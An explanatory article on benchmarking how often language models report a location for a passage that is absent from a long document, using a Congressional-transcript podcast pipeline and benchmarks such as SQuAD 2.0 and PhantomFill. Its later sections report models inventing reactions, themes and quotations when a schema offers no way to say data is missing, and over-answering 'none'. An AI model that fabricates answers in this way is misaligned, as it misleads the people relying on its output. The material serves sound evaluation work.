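# Measuring how often language models claim to find a passage that is not in the document

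## What the test asks a model to do

Large language models can take in a document of several hundred pages and locate a given passage in it. A correct reply either gives the passage's location or reports that the document does not contain it. Most of the well-known tests cover only the first kind of reply. Testing the second requires asking for text that the document lacks and counting how often the model gives a location anyway.

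A small invented case contains the whole task. Transcription software has turned the recording of a debate into five sentences, each with its start and end time in milliseconds:

| Start | End | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 14,100 | The clerk will read the title. |
| 14,600 | 19,300 | This bill would repair forty bridges in the United States. |
| 19,900 | 23,400 | My district has waited nine years for this money. |
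| 23,800 | 27,000 | I ask my colleagues to vote yes. |
| 27,300 | 28,400 | I yield my time. |

If a model is asked to find "My district has waited nine years for this money," the correct answer is start 19,900, end 23,400. If it is asked to find "Our farmers cannot survive another dry summer," the only correct answer is that the passage is absent, because nobody in the recording says that. A reply of "23,800 to 27,000" would be a false positive.

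The text in the request is the *target passage*, and the transcript is the *searched document*. The *passage length* is the number of consecutive sentences in the target passage. For example, a request for the third and fourth sentences together has a passage length of 2, and its answer is start 19,900, end 27,000. The farmers' sentence might come from the transcript of another day's debate, which would be its *source document*. A target passage that does not occur in the searched document is a *null target*. A *false positive* is any location reported for a null target, however plausible, because an absent passage has no nearly correct location.

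Whether a passage counts as absent depends on whether the instructions ask for an *exact match*, which repeats the passage word for word, or a *fuzzy match*, which allows small differences. For example, "This bill would repair forty bridges in the U.S." differs from the second sentence by one abbreviation. The request has no answer if the match must be exact, but the answer is 14,600 to 19,300 if a fuzzy match is allowed. The tester has to settle which kind of match applies before calling any answer false.

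### Why anyone asks a language model

A word-for-word request doesn't require a language model. Ordinary string search, like that in any text editor, compares characters and either finds the passage or does not, using very little computation. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, a benchmark for finding quotations in timestamped transcripts, advises against using a model when the quotation is verbatim.

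String search finds no match for either the passage about the "U.S." bridges or the one about the farmers, although only the first is in the recording. A model might be worth using if it can tell these two cases apart.

McCammon, an independent researcher, ran into the problem while building an automated podcast about the US Congress. A language model picks quotations from the Congressional Record, the official printed account of the debates. Other software transcribes the audio of the same sitting and timestamps each sentence. A search step then has to find each quotation in the transcript so that an editing program can insert the matching audio into the narration. A single sitting typically produces more than 2,500 sentences, or roughly 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much to align by hand.

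The Record and the transcript rarely match exactly. The Record is edited. According to House Practice's *Congressional Record* (2024), a chapter in the House's guide to its own procedure, it has to be "substantially verbatim", and members may authorise technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to their remarks. Transcription also adds errors. In one stretch of transcript that McCammon prints, from the debate on H.R. 2056, the software wrote "HR56" and broke a sentence in two after the full stop in "D.C." Elsewhere, "Rule XX" becomes "Rule 20". The model that picks the quotations may also change "will not" to "won't", even when told to copy exactly. A programmer could write a rule for each of these differences, but McCammon objects that the list of rules never ends.

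Models can still locate lightly reworded passages, but less reliably. McCammon had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, lightly reword 60 passages, in one case changing "PBS" to "Public Broadcasting Service". The new text was on average 91% similar to the old, measured by character edits. Five of the six models compared located fewer of the reworded passages than of the originals, by roughly four to ten percentage points.

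H.R. 2056 provides a borderline case of a "fuzzy" match. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate, opposed the bill on the floor, and a written statement from Norton's office after the vote makes much the same argument in much the same order. Where the floor transcript has "Many states, cities and counties have reached the same conclusion", the statement has "many states, cities and counties agree". A journalist who copied the statement's wording and asked for the audio might be glad to get the floor version, but a tester who had defined a fuzzy match as a change of punctuation or abbreviation would have to count that answer as a false positive.

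A null target can occur in this pipeline without a tester inventing one, because the Record contains words that nobody spoke. House Practice explains that members may insert speeches they never delivered, a custom that goes back at least to 1852. The Congressional Record (2025) for June 11, the day of the H.R. 2056 debate, prints the bill in full, although the clerk read out only its title. It also prints at length two letters against the bill that Norton asked to include, from the District's council and its attorney general. A quotation from either letter is therefore in the Record but not in the audio. The printed edition uses a special typeface for words that a member inserted rather than spoke, according to the front page of the Congressional Record (2025) for September 17, but a program that works on plain text may well lose that distinction.

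If the model marks the attorney general's sentence as absent, the pipeline can drop the quotation or pass it to a person. If the model returns a location instead, the editing program extracts the audio at that point, and listeners hear the narrator introduce one argument and then a member of Congress making another. The timestamps don't indicate whether the match was a guess. A false positive wastes a few minutes when somebody listens to every clip before broadcast, but McCammon wanted a programme that runs without that check.

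### Three tasks that look similar

Researchers have studied missing answers for much longer than missing passages. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) presented SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that mixes answerable questions with 53,775 crowdworker-written questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. One paragraph, from an article on the Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The paragraph doesn't give it, but it mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act nearby, which looks like an answer. The best system tested had an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, of 85.8 on the older dataset, where every question was answerable. It scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. Systems improved quickly, and *Unanswerable Questions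 about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that one from 2019 reached 83.

Rajpurkar and colleagues' explanation for the drop also applies to passage search. If every question has an answer in the paragraph, a system can pick the words that seem most related to the question without checking whether they answer it. But checking an answer requires working out what the paragraph implies, because the question doesn't supply the wording to look for, and a negation or a swapped date can mislead the system. In passage search, the request contains the wording or something close to it, so the system only has to check whether it is in the document.

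Identifying what someone has deleted from a text is another, different task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete poem and a student's recitation that skipped some lines, then asked which lines the student had missed. The model sees both versions and answers with a piece of text. This can be treated as many passage searches at once. If a hundred-line poem is missing ten lines in the recitation, the model has to search for a hundred lines, ten of which are absent, without being told which to look up next. A request that names a single passage requires only one search, so the many poor results *AbsenceBench* found on deleted lines do not translate directly into a rate of false positives.

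Models also invent quotations. This is easy to confuse with a false positive, because in both cases a quotation doesn't match the document. McCammon describes a case from a related project in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had to return the last three sentences of a speech. It returned three sentences that the speaker had said, but skipped two others between the second and the third. The error was in the text the model wrote. In passage search, the person or program making the request supplies the text, and the model writes only a location. The model can give the correct start and end times of a real sentence and still be wrong, because that sentence is not the one requested.

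One of the two faults can lead to the other. If the podcast's first model splices a quotation together, the search step has to look for a run of sentences that nobody spoke in that form, and the correct answer is that the passage is absent.

### Why finding a planted sentence is no evidence

The standard test of whether a model can find things in a long document is the "needle in a haystack". The tester plants a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a version in which the needle recommends eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park and the haystack comes from an essay by the programmer Paul Graham. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides a passphrase of five random characters in old books and scores whether the model's answer contains it. Models have scored very high on such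 tests for some time. McCammon's survey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 found the needle at every position in a million tokens, and Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Claude 3.

In all of these tests, the needle is in the document. A model that never reports absence and always returns the location of the text most similar to the request would score 100 out of 100 on planted sentences, because the closest text is always the planted sentence itself. On 100 null targets, the same model would make 100 false positives. A second model that recognises every null target would also score 100 on the planted sentences. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to 100%, and moving from 95% to 99% on the planted sentences does not narrow that range.

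Mixing answerable and unanswerable requests keeps a model from scoring well by always answering or always declining. In the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions have no answer, so a system that declines every question scores 48.9 and one that answers every question scores at most 51.1.

There is also direct evidence that models find the task harder when they must decide whether the passage exists. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) planted sentences that tied a "magic number" to a given word, asked for the number, and added one line to the prompt allowing the answer "none" if no such number existed. Although the number was always there, the added line lowered accuracy by 32% in documents of 128,000 tokens, averaged over the models. OpenAI's o3-mini-high was especially prone to answering "none". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer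 ones may do better. Wrongly answering "none" is the opposite of a false positive, and the usual version of the test can't show this error because it doesn't allow that answer. When the researchers tested documents with no correct number, only four decoy sentences of the same form, the models often returned a number from one of the decoys.

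## Building a request for text that is not in the document

The simplest way to get a passage that a document lacks is to take it from a different document. McCammon did this by asking models to find sentences from the House transcript of June 12, 2025 in the transcript of June 11. The paper doesn't describe any check that the sentences were absent, and consecutive sittings of the same chamber share a good deal of text, such as the daily call to order and members' similarly worded requests to speak for a minute. If a null target appears in both transcripts, the tester will count a correct answer as a false positive.

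### The document swap, step by step

A careful swap takes seven steps:

1. Pick two documents of the same kind, for example two House sittings from the same transcription software. A passage from the printed Congressional Record, with its colons and semicolons, might look out of place in a machine transcript, and a model could then reject it on style alone.
2. Draw passages of each length from one document, using the same rules as for the passages that are present. Otherwise the two groups may differ in more than presence. In a run over ten transcripts, McCammon accepted only passages that occurred once and whose sentences all had at least 20 characters. That rule excludes "I yield back." (13 characters) but not "The House will be in order." (27). Some passages will drop out later, so it helps to draw more than the test needs.
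3. Normalise a copy of both texts for searching: lower case, no punctuation, one form for each abbreviation and one notation for numbers. The model still gets the originals. Without this step, a search treats "LGBTQ+" and the software's "L, G, B, T, Q, plus" as different text. Convert numbers but never delete them, or a request about forty bridges will match a sentence about fifty.
4. Search the other document for exact copies of the whole passage, and then of each sentence in it. This catches the plainest mislabels. Run the document together into one string first, because a line-by-line search would miss a passage that the software had split differently.
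5. Search again for near matches, to catch copies that differ by a contraction or a misheard word.
6. Read the doubtful cases in context, because a similarity score doesn't measure meaning.
7. Fix the labels before running any model. A tester who has already seen a model's plausible reply may be tempted to change the label to suit it.

The exact search is enough when a test asks about an exact phrase. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built 533 sets of questions about whether a given phrase occurs in a list of conference papers or on a drug label. They confirmed by exact matching on normalised text that the phrase was in none of the versions the models would read, and excluded any item with evidence for a "yes". A test that allows fuzzy matches also needs the fifth and sixth steps.

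For near matches, a tester can use McCammon's method for finding quotations, which relies on RapidFuzz, a software library that scores how similar two strings are. One search compares the quotation with each sentence of the transcript and keeps up to three that score above 70%. A second search joins the whole transcript together and finds the stretch that best matches the quotation, which picks up short or broken quotations. McCammon found that either search alone failed in some cases. To check that a passage is absent, the tester should also compare each of its sentences separately, because a ten-sentence passage scores below 20% against a single sentence of typical length, even if that sentence is one of the ten.

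No similarity threshold can replace reading the text, because a harmless change can lower the score more than one that alters the meaning. The invented sentence "This bill would repair forty bridges in the United States" stays 81% similar by character edits when "United States" becomes "U.S.", and 97% similar when "forty" becomes "fifty". Normalisation handles this abbreviation, but not every rewording that a speaker or an editor might produce.

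It is also a mistake to discard every near match. Those that turn out on reading to be absent from the document belong in the test. *RzenEmbed* (2025), which describes the training of a search model, leaves out any sampled non-match whose similarity to the right answer exceeds a threshold, because text sampled as a non-match sometimes does match. That may work well in training, where there are plenty of other samples, but a tester who did the same would lose the null targets most likely to cause false positives, and the measured false-positive rate would be too low.

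In a small test, one person can read the closest text for every null target. In a larger one, somebody should read all the cases above the threshold and a random sample of those below it. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their "unanswerable" questions, which crowdworkers had written to have no answer, they found that 7 had one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports the opposite error. A string search found a correct answer in the context of all 1,000 questions, but in an audit of 200, 4% of the contexts were rated insufficient. Errors of this size matter when models rarely make mistakes, because if 7% of the null targets are actually present, a model that makes no mistakes will show a false-positive rate of 7%.

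### Text that recurs or is partly there

The tester has to choose between an exact and a fuzzy match, and also decide whether the model must find the whole passage or any part of it. "Any part" needs a minimum size, since almost every passage shares the word "the" with the document. Here it means at least one complete sentence, word for word.

| Passage from the other day | Whole passage, exact | Whole passage, fuzzy | Any part |
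|---|---|---|---|
| "I yield back", said on both days | Present | Present | Present |
| Ten sentences, one of which recurs | Absent | Absent | Present |
| A quotation that a member reads out again | Present | Present | Present |
| The same sentence with one number changed | Absent | Absent, if numbers must agree | Absent |

"I yield back" ends many speeches, so it can't serve as a null target. It is also a poor choice for a passage that is present, unless the scoring accepts every occurrence. Longer stock phrases are harder to use because their wording varies. GPT-5 gave wrong timestamps in all three attempts to find a sentence in the document that begins "I asked to address the House for one minute". McCammon attributes this to the natural variability of models. Near copies may also have contributed, since members open short speeches with some version of that sentence. A fuzzy matching rule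 would probably count it as present in most other days' transcripts too.

With a ten-sentence passage, the correct answer can depend on how the instruction is worded. Suppose the passage is a speech about farming that ends with "I ask my colleagues to vote yes." The same sentence appears at 23,800 to 27,000 in the invented bridge debate, but the other nine do not appear there. If the model has to find the whole passage, a reply of "23,800 to 27,000" is a false positive. If it has to find any part, that reply is correct, and reporting absence would be a false negative. McCammon writes that the prompt covered the case where the "target sentence(s)" could not be identified, which a model could reasonably read either way. Any confusion would affect long passages most, because they contain more sentences that might recur.

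If the document contains only part of the requested passage, it may be unclear whether the model should return a location. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by telling the model to return one only if every sentence of the passage occurs, in the same order and without gaps. An audio editor needs that rule, because half a quotation is useless in a podcast, but someone tracing how often a party repeats a slogan would want partial matches too.

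A third option is to label each sentence separately. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) does this for questions that a source covers only in part, where a model should answer some parts and decline the others. For the farming speech, this would label nine sentences absent and one present. Separate labels give more information than a single label, but they also change the test, because the model is now told to check every sentence.

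A sentence from the second day may also appear in the first because one member is quoting another. An opponent of the bridge bill might repeat a line from the day before, "My district has waited nine years for this money." If the tester draws that sentence from the second day, it is present in the first, whoever said it. The same is true if members on both days read from one letter. If the software has written "Yesterday we heard that my district has waited nine years for this money" as a single sentence, that exact sentence is absent from the first day, and the tester has to use the fuzzy rule to decide whether four extra words are a small difference. A request for the moment when a particular member said the sentence would need yet another label if the first day has the same words from a different speaker.

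When a request changes a number, the exact label is easy to assign. "Fifty bridges" is absent from a transcript that has only "forty bridges". A fuzzy rule should normally give the same result, because McCammon's reworded passages were supposed to keep their meaning, and a different number changes it. Transcription errors are the exception. The software that turned "H.R. 2056" into "HR56" could also get a sum of money wrong, so the speakers on the two days may have said the same figure even if the transcripts differ. If the fuzzy rule allows for transcription errors, the tester has to listen to the recording.

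### Other ways to make a passage absent

A tester can delete a passage from a document and then ask for it, instead of swapping documents. The topic, speakers and vocabulary stay the same, and the same request can be answered from the uncut document. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed one example from each of 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In the Pali puzzle, for instance, the removed sentence contained the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), which two of the questions require.

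Deleting a passage doesn't always remove the information in it. In 7 of the 53 puzzles, no single deletion removed a word that a question depended on, because the other examples repeated it. Majmudar and Filatova also acknowledge that their criterion, whether a complete word occurs elsewhere, is approximate, since a solver may recover a missing word from its stem. Stock phrases cause the same problem in a transcript, where dozens of copies of "I yield back" may remain after one is deleted. The exact and fuzzy searches are therefore as necessary after a deletion as after a swap.

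A deletion can also leave a visible gap. Without the third sentence of the bridge debate, the timestamps jump from 19,300 to 23,800 milliseconds. A model could notice the jump and report the missing interval, or take it as a hint that the tester had cut something. Shifting the later timestamps closes the gap, but the document is still shorter. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* avoids the change in length by giving the model five passages every time. When it removes the passages that contain the answer, it replaces them with others that a search engine ranked highly for the question but that lack the answer.

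Text that replaces a removed passage can also contain the answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) guards against this in a test built on a guide to criminal charges in Victoria, Australia. It removes the supporting passage and every other passage from the same numbered topic, and takes no replacements from that topic.

The wording of the request matters more when a sentence has been deleted from a transcript, because somebody still said it. Min and colleagues give an example from the label of the drug atropine. The question is whether Section 5 contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function", which appears in none of the extracts. If the model has all of Section 5, the correct answer is "no", but if it has only subsection 5.2, the correct answer is "unknown". A request about a cut transcript should likewise ask whether the passage is in the text supplied,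 not whether anybody said it in the House that day.

Another method is to change details of a sentence that is in the document. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, did this with French clinical documents. They wrote eight templates for medical facts, such as a prescription or a blood pressure reading, each with two to four blanks to fill from short word lists. They inserted one filled template at the start, middle or end of a document of 512 to 8,192 tokens. The task is to tell whether a given fact is in the document. The negative examples fill the same template with other values. In one pair, the patient receives 200 mg of morphine intravenously in one sentence and 500 mg of tramadol by mouth in the other.

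This keeps the sentence structure and the subject constant, so a model can't reject the request for being off topic. But the prescription example changes the dose, the drug and the route together, so a model has to notice only one of the changes. A stricter version would change only one. Touchent and de la Clergerie tested encoders, which turn a text into numbers and don't write replies, so their scores don't carry over to chat models. They trained a small classifier on those numbers to decide between present and absent. It was right 51.6% of the time with one kind of encoder and 62.2% with the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

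Changed details cause wrong labels if the fuzzy rule is loose or the new values occur elsewhere in the document. They can also make a test too easy. A careless change may produce an implausible sentence, such as one giving a lethal dose, which a model could reject without searching. Systems can also learn the pattern that mechanical edits follow. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same systems on different kinds of unanswerable question. The best F1 score was 89.6 on questions made by swapping names, numbers and antonyms according to rules, compared with 67.6 on questions that crowdworkers wrote. One way to keep the request natural is to edit the document instead, for example by changing "forty" to "fifty" in the transcript and asking for the original sentence.

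Passages from an unrelated subject are the safest to label as absent, but they are the least informative. A paragraph from a cookery book is almost certainly absent from a House transcript, but a model can tell that from the subject alone. This can happen even when the topics are closer. Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried pairing questions with other paragraphs of the same article, and the best system scored 83.0, about 15 points more than on the crowdworkers' questions. Many of those paragraphs had too little to do with the question to seem to answer it, and some may have contained the answer in other words. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) includes the extreme case of a question with a blank passage among its training examples.

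The document swap falls between these. It uses real sentences in a real document, so a model has no cuts or edits to detect, but its difficulty varies with how much the two documents have in common. A good plan is to use swapped passages for the main result and add a smaller group with one changed detail. The two rates should stay separate, because their average would depend mostly on how many of each the tester included.

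### Seeking the same passage in both documents

Suppose a tester asks a model to find passages from Tuesday's transcript in Wednesday's, and compares the results with those for Wednesday's own passages. Any difference might come from the passages themselves, since Tuesday's could be longer or more distinctive. A matched design rules this out by asking for each passage twice, once in its source document and once in the other. The request is worded the same way both times, so only the document and the correct answer change.

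The matched design uses the same passage in both requests but different documents. McCammon's test instead used one document, the June 11 transcript, and had the model search it for passages from both days. The June 12 passages could have been matched by searching for them in the June 12 transcript as well. But that transcript has 44,094 tokens, compared with about 120,000 for June 11, so the requests whose passage was present would have come with a much shorter document.

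Drawing passages from both days and requesting each one from both transcripts balances the transcript lengths between present and absent requests. Twelve passages of each of five lengths from each day would make 120 passages and 240 requests, with 60 present passages and 60 null targets for each transcript. The tester can also cut the longer transcript to the length of the shorter. Cutting cannot introduce a copy of a null target, so the "absent" labels remain valid, but it may remove passages that should be present. Padding the shorter transcript with a third day's debate keeps those passages but may introduce copies of null targets, so the tester has to repeat the search for copies.

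Balancing the documents does not remove the effect of topic. A passage nearly always fits the subject of its own document and often doesn't fit the other. If Tuesday's debate is about bridges and Wednesday's is about farming, a model could answer most of the requests correctly by checking only the subject. Dates can also reveal the answer. The date appears as a sentence near the beginning of the June 11 transcript, so a passage that mentions June 12 as "today" is easy to reject.

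Two days of debate on the same bill are better for this purpose, although they share more text and take more reading. When no such pair exists, the tester can record how similar each null target is to the closest text in the searched document, and report the false-positive rate separately for high and low similarity. Readers are then less likely to mistake a low rate on passages that resemble nothing in the document for a low rate in general.

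### What to publish with the results

Other people can check the labels only if they have the material behind them. A published test should include:

- both documents in the exact form the model received, with their lengths in tokens;
- every target passage, its place in the source document and the rules for drawing it, including any minimum sentence length;
- the number of passages that the tester discarded, and why;
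- the normalisation rules, the similarity measure and the threshold for reading a case;
- the closest text to each null target in the searched document, with its score;
- the matching rule: exact or fuzzy, whole passage or any part, the smallest part that counts, and whether numbers must agree;
- how many cases people read, how often they disagreed, and whether they fixed the labels before running the models;
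- the full prompt, and the model's reply to each request, so that a reader who disagrees with a label can recompute the rate.

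## How a model can report that the passage is absent

After fixing the labels, the tester has to decide what a model should return for a null target. This reply, the *absence signal*, must be one that a program can distinguish from a location. The choice of signal affects how often models report absence and how reliably a program can read those reports.

Most testers ask for the reply in JSON, a text format that puts a name before each value, so that a program can pick out the start time without interpreting a sentence. They often add a *schema*, which lists the fields of the reply and the values each field may hold. In the invented bridge debate, the correct reply to a request for "My district has waited nine years for this money" might be `{"start_ms": 19900, "end_ms": 23400}`. The farmers' sentence is not in that debate, and a model could report this in at least six ways:

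| Absence signal | Sample reply | What counts as absence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel value | `{"start_ms": 0, "end_ms": 0}` | Both numbers are zero | Zero may be a real time, or the model may write only one zero |
| Null | `{"start_ms": null, "end_ms": null}` | Both values are null | The model leaves the fields out, or the schema allows only numbers |
| Empty list | `{"matches": []}` | The list has no items | The scoring program may create an empty list itself after a failed reply |
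| Fixed word | `none` | The answer is exactly this word | The model adds a number or a comment |
| Yes/no field | `{"found": false, "start_ms": null, "end_ms": null}` | "found" is false and there are no times | The fields contradict each other |
| Free prose | "That sentence is not in the transcript." | A person or a second model decides | The reply hedges |

### Zeros, nulls and other signals

McCammon used the sentinel value, requiring the model to return zero for both the start and end times if it could not identify the passage. Any other range counted as a false positive. A program that accepts only numbers can read this answer without modification. The zeros were also unambiguous in the House transcript of June 11 because its first sentence starts at 34,090 milliseconds.

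In other recordings, the first sentence does start at zero. If somebody trims the bridge debate so that it opens with the clerk, the first sentence runs from 0 to 2,100, and a program that checks only the start time will mistake this correct location for an absence signal. Checking that both numbers are zero prevents this, because every sentence takes some time to say. That check doesn't work if the model returns sentence numbers that count from zero, because "0 to 0" is then the correct location of the first sentence. Python's string search avoids the problem by returning −1 when it finds nothing, since no position is negative.

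A half-filled reply such as "0 to 5,000" is harder to classify because it could be a claim about the first five seconds or a sentinel with one wrong number. McCammon's rule counts it as a false positive, which is reasonable for the podcast because the editing program would insert the first five seconds of the recording. A reply of "null to 27,000" is better counted as invalid than as a location, since no program can cut a clip without a start time.

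Null means that a field has no value, so it can't be confused with a real time if the program tests for null specifically. In Python, the common shortcut `if not start_ms` treats zero and null alike, so it would mark a passage at the very beginning of the recording as absent.

A model may leave a field empty because it can't do the extraction, rather than because it searched and found nothing. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, describes models that understand the task but can't complete it, and return correctly structured JSON with most fields empty. Some very small models return only the schema. If every target in a test were null, a model that left every field empty would get a perfect score.

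An empty list suits a search that may have several matches, because the same field can hold any number of locations, including none. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) gave models excerpts from research papers and asked them to copy out the parts that answered a query, or to return an empty array if there were none. Of 100 excerpts, 53 contained nothing relevant. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer extracts, returned nothing for only 35, so it must have extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant excerpts. A much smaller model trained for the task returned nothing for 60, so it must have missed relevant text in at least 7.

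When a model is asked to report absence with a fixed word, the usual difficulty is that it adds other text. Kim and colleagues found that models sometimes gave numbers alongside "none", especially when asked for several numbers. A program would record such a reply as an absence signal if it searched for the word, but as an answer if it searched for digits. The word may also change with the language of the prompt. When asked in Polish, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered "Brak" ("none"), then continued in Korean and Chinese. A program that compared the whole reply with one word would have rejected it.

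A separate yes/no field makes the model's decision explicit, but the other fields may contradict it. Suppose the passage is absent and the model replies `{"found": false, "start_ms": 23800, "end_ms": 27000}`. A scoring program that reads only `found` records a correct answer, while an editing program that reads only the times inserts the wrong clip. Both programs need the same rule, and the safest is to treat any contradictory reply as invalid.

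Free prose is the hardest format for a program to score, though it is the easiest for a person to read. For example, the reply "That sentence does not appear, but the closest match is at 23,800" reports absence and also gives a location. A tester would need a rule for scoring such replies and probably a second model to apply it.

### Omitted fields and refusals

A model may also leave out the fields and return `{}`. Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called ExtractBench, ask a system to fill in a schema from a business document, but they would score that reply differently.

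The benchmark *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes a value, an explicit null and a missing field. It counts a missing field as an omission if the document has a value, and a supplied value as a hallucination if the correct answer is null. Ferguson and colleagues separate the two errors because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination may add false information to whatever system uses the data.

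In *ExtractBench*, the July benchmark, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tell some of the models to return null for anything the document doesn't contain. They treat a missing field as a null and give full credit for either when null is correct. A wrong null and an invented value receive the same penalty, since each lowers both precision (the share of returned values that are right) and recall (the share of expected values that the system got right). For certain checkboxes, both "false" and null are accepted. Systems get no credit for correctly returning an empty list.

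The July rule is sensible for a form with hundreds of fields, many of them blank, but a poor choice for passage search, because a model that replied `{}` to every request would be scored as correct on every null target. A tester should keep the states apart, as the February benchmark does, and count a missing field as an invalid reply.

Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave a score of zero to any document for which a system refused, failed or returned no JSON object. Kim and colleagues instead discarded refusals, along with replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer. This choice can change the false-positive rate considerably. Suppose a model receives 100 null targets and returns 12 locations, 48 absence signals and 40 refusals. Its false-positive rate is 12% if the tester keeps the refusals in the total and 20% if the tester drops them.

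A refusal is not a false positive, because it gives no location. But it isn't a correct report of absence either, since the model may have refused for a reason unrelated to the search. The best course is to keep refusals in the total and also report their number separately.

### A schema with no room for absence

Some schemas give the model no way to report absence. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tests what models do in that case. Its main test uses 40 invented social-media posts that show how many likes and replies each received, but not what any reply said. The model has to describe how people reacted, but the input doesn't contain this information, so every description is made up.

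Usman asked the same question about the same posts in three response formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a schema in which every field had an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" for fields with a fixed list of choices or null for the rest. The third was a schema with no escape values that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained an invented answer.

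| Model | Prose | Schema with escape | Schema without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused 40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
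| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The GPT-5.5 row is the clearest evidence that the format matters. The model invented a reaction once in 40 attempts in prose, never in the format with the escape value, and every time in the format without it. It could evidently detect that the replies were missing, since it did so in the first two formats.

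The nine models below Claude Sonnet in the table have downloadable weights, and most of them invented answers whatever the format. Usman writes that all nine ignore the escape value, which slightly overstates the result, because Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing an answer in 40% of its trials with the schema that includes it. Its 60% rate of invented answers comes from 40 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. The results for the three Claude models don't follow their size. Haiku, the smallest, refused the third schema every time and explained why in prose, which is honest but unreadable to a program that expects JSON. The larger Sonnet usually filled in the schema.

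A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the schema had no escape value, GPT-5.5 again invented something in every reply, but only in some fields. It chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 replies but never invented a quotation, and wrote a disclaimer such as "no quote available" in the quotation field. The Claude models invented nothing in any format. Opus returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they were not refusing all such forms.

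Usman also tried adding an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no data on reactions. When models answered in prose, this reduced invented answers from 39% to 4%, but those figures come from an earlier version of the task and aren't comparable with the table. With the schema with no escape value, the instruction made no difference to four of the six models (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 4 models). Phi-4's rate of invented answers fell from 100% to zero because it returned null in every field, and Opus avoided inventing answers with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, which is enough to show a change from 100% to zero but not a small effect.

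Because the models in these tests could still break the schema, as Haiku did, Usman ran five of the open models with software that blocks any output the schema doesn't allow. They invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. None of the five used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two of them used it, 12 times in all, for a less important field about how controversial the post was. In a typical case, the model gave a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented quotation, then reported insufficient evidence of controversy. Usman concludes that the models notice the escape value but avoid it where using it would mean giving no answer, though 12 uses by two models are weak evidence for this.

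These percentages don't estimate false-positive rates in passage search, because a model can easily see that a post has no replies but has to check a whole transcript to establish that a sentence is missing. The lesson about fields probably does apply to passage search. A start time is more like the fixed list of sentiments than the quotation, because a number can't include a disclaimer. If a schema requires two times and the prompt gives no value that means "absent", even a model that recognises that the passage is missing can only return a location or break the format. McCammon's prompt avoided this by using 0 to 0 to mean "absent".

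### The cost of offering "none"

Giving a model a way to report absence can also lead it to do so too often. Kim and colleagues added the sentence that allowed "none" even though "none" was never correct, so the addition could not have improved any answer. Accuracy fell by 32%, and wrong answers of "none" were a large part of the fall.

Kim and colleagues suggest two explanations. The sentence may make models too cautious, or the models may have trained on versions of the test that never allowed "none" as an answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. If the second explanation is right, the drawback would be easier to remove, by including unanswerable requests in training.

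None-NIAH (NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack"), the same benchmark's test with only decoys, covers the opposite error. The instructions are the same, but "none" is the only correct answer. Together, the two tasks can identify both models that answer "none" too readily and models that almost never do. The decoys are harder to reject than most passages from another day's debate would be, because they repeat the missing sentence with only the word and the number changed.

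The 32% comes from older models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. It is also an aggregate across 26 languages, some of which these models handled badly, so it doesn't indicate how much the added sentence would hurt a current model's retrieval in English. A tester can measure this effect directly by requesting the same passages, all of them in the document, with and without the option to report absence in the prompt.

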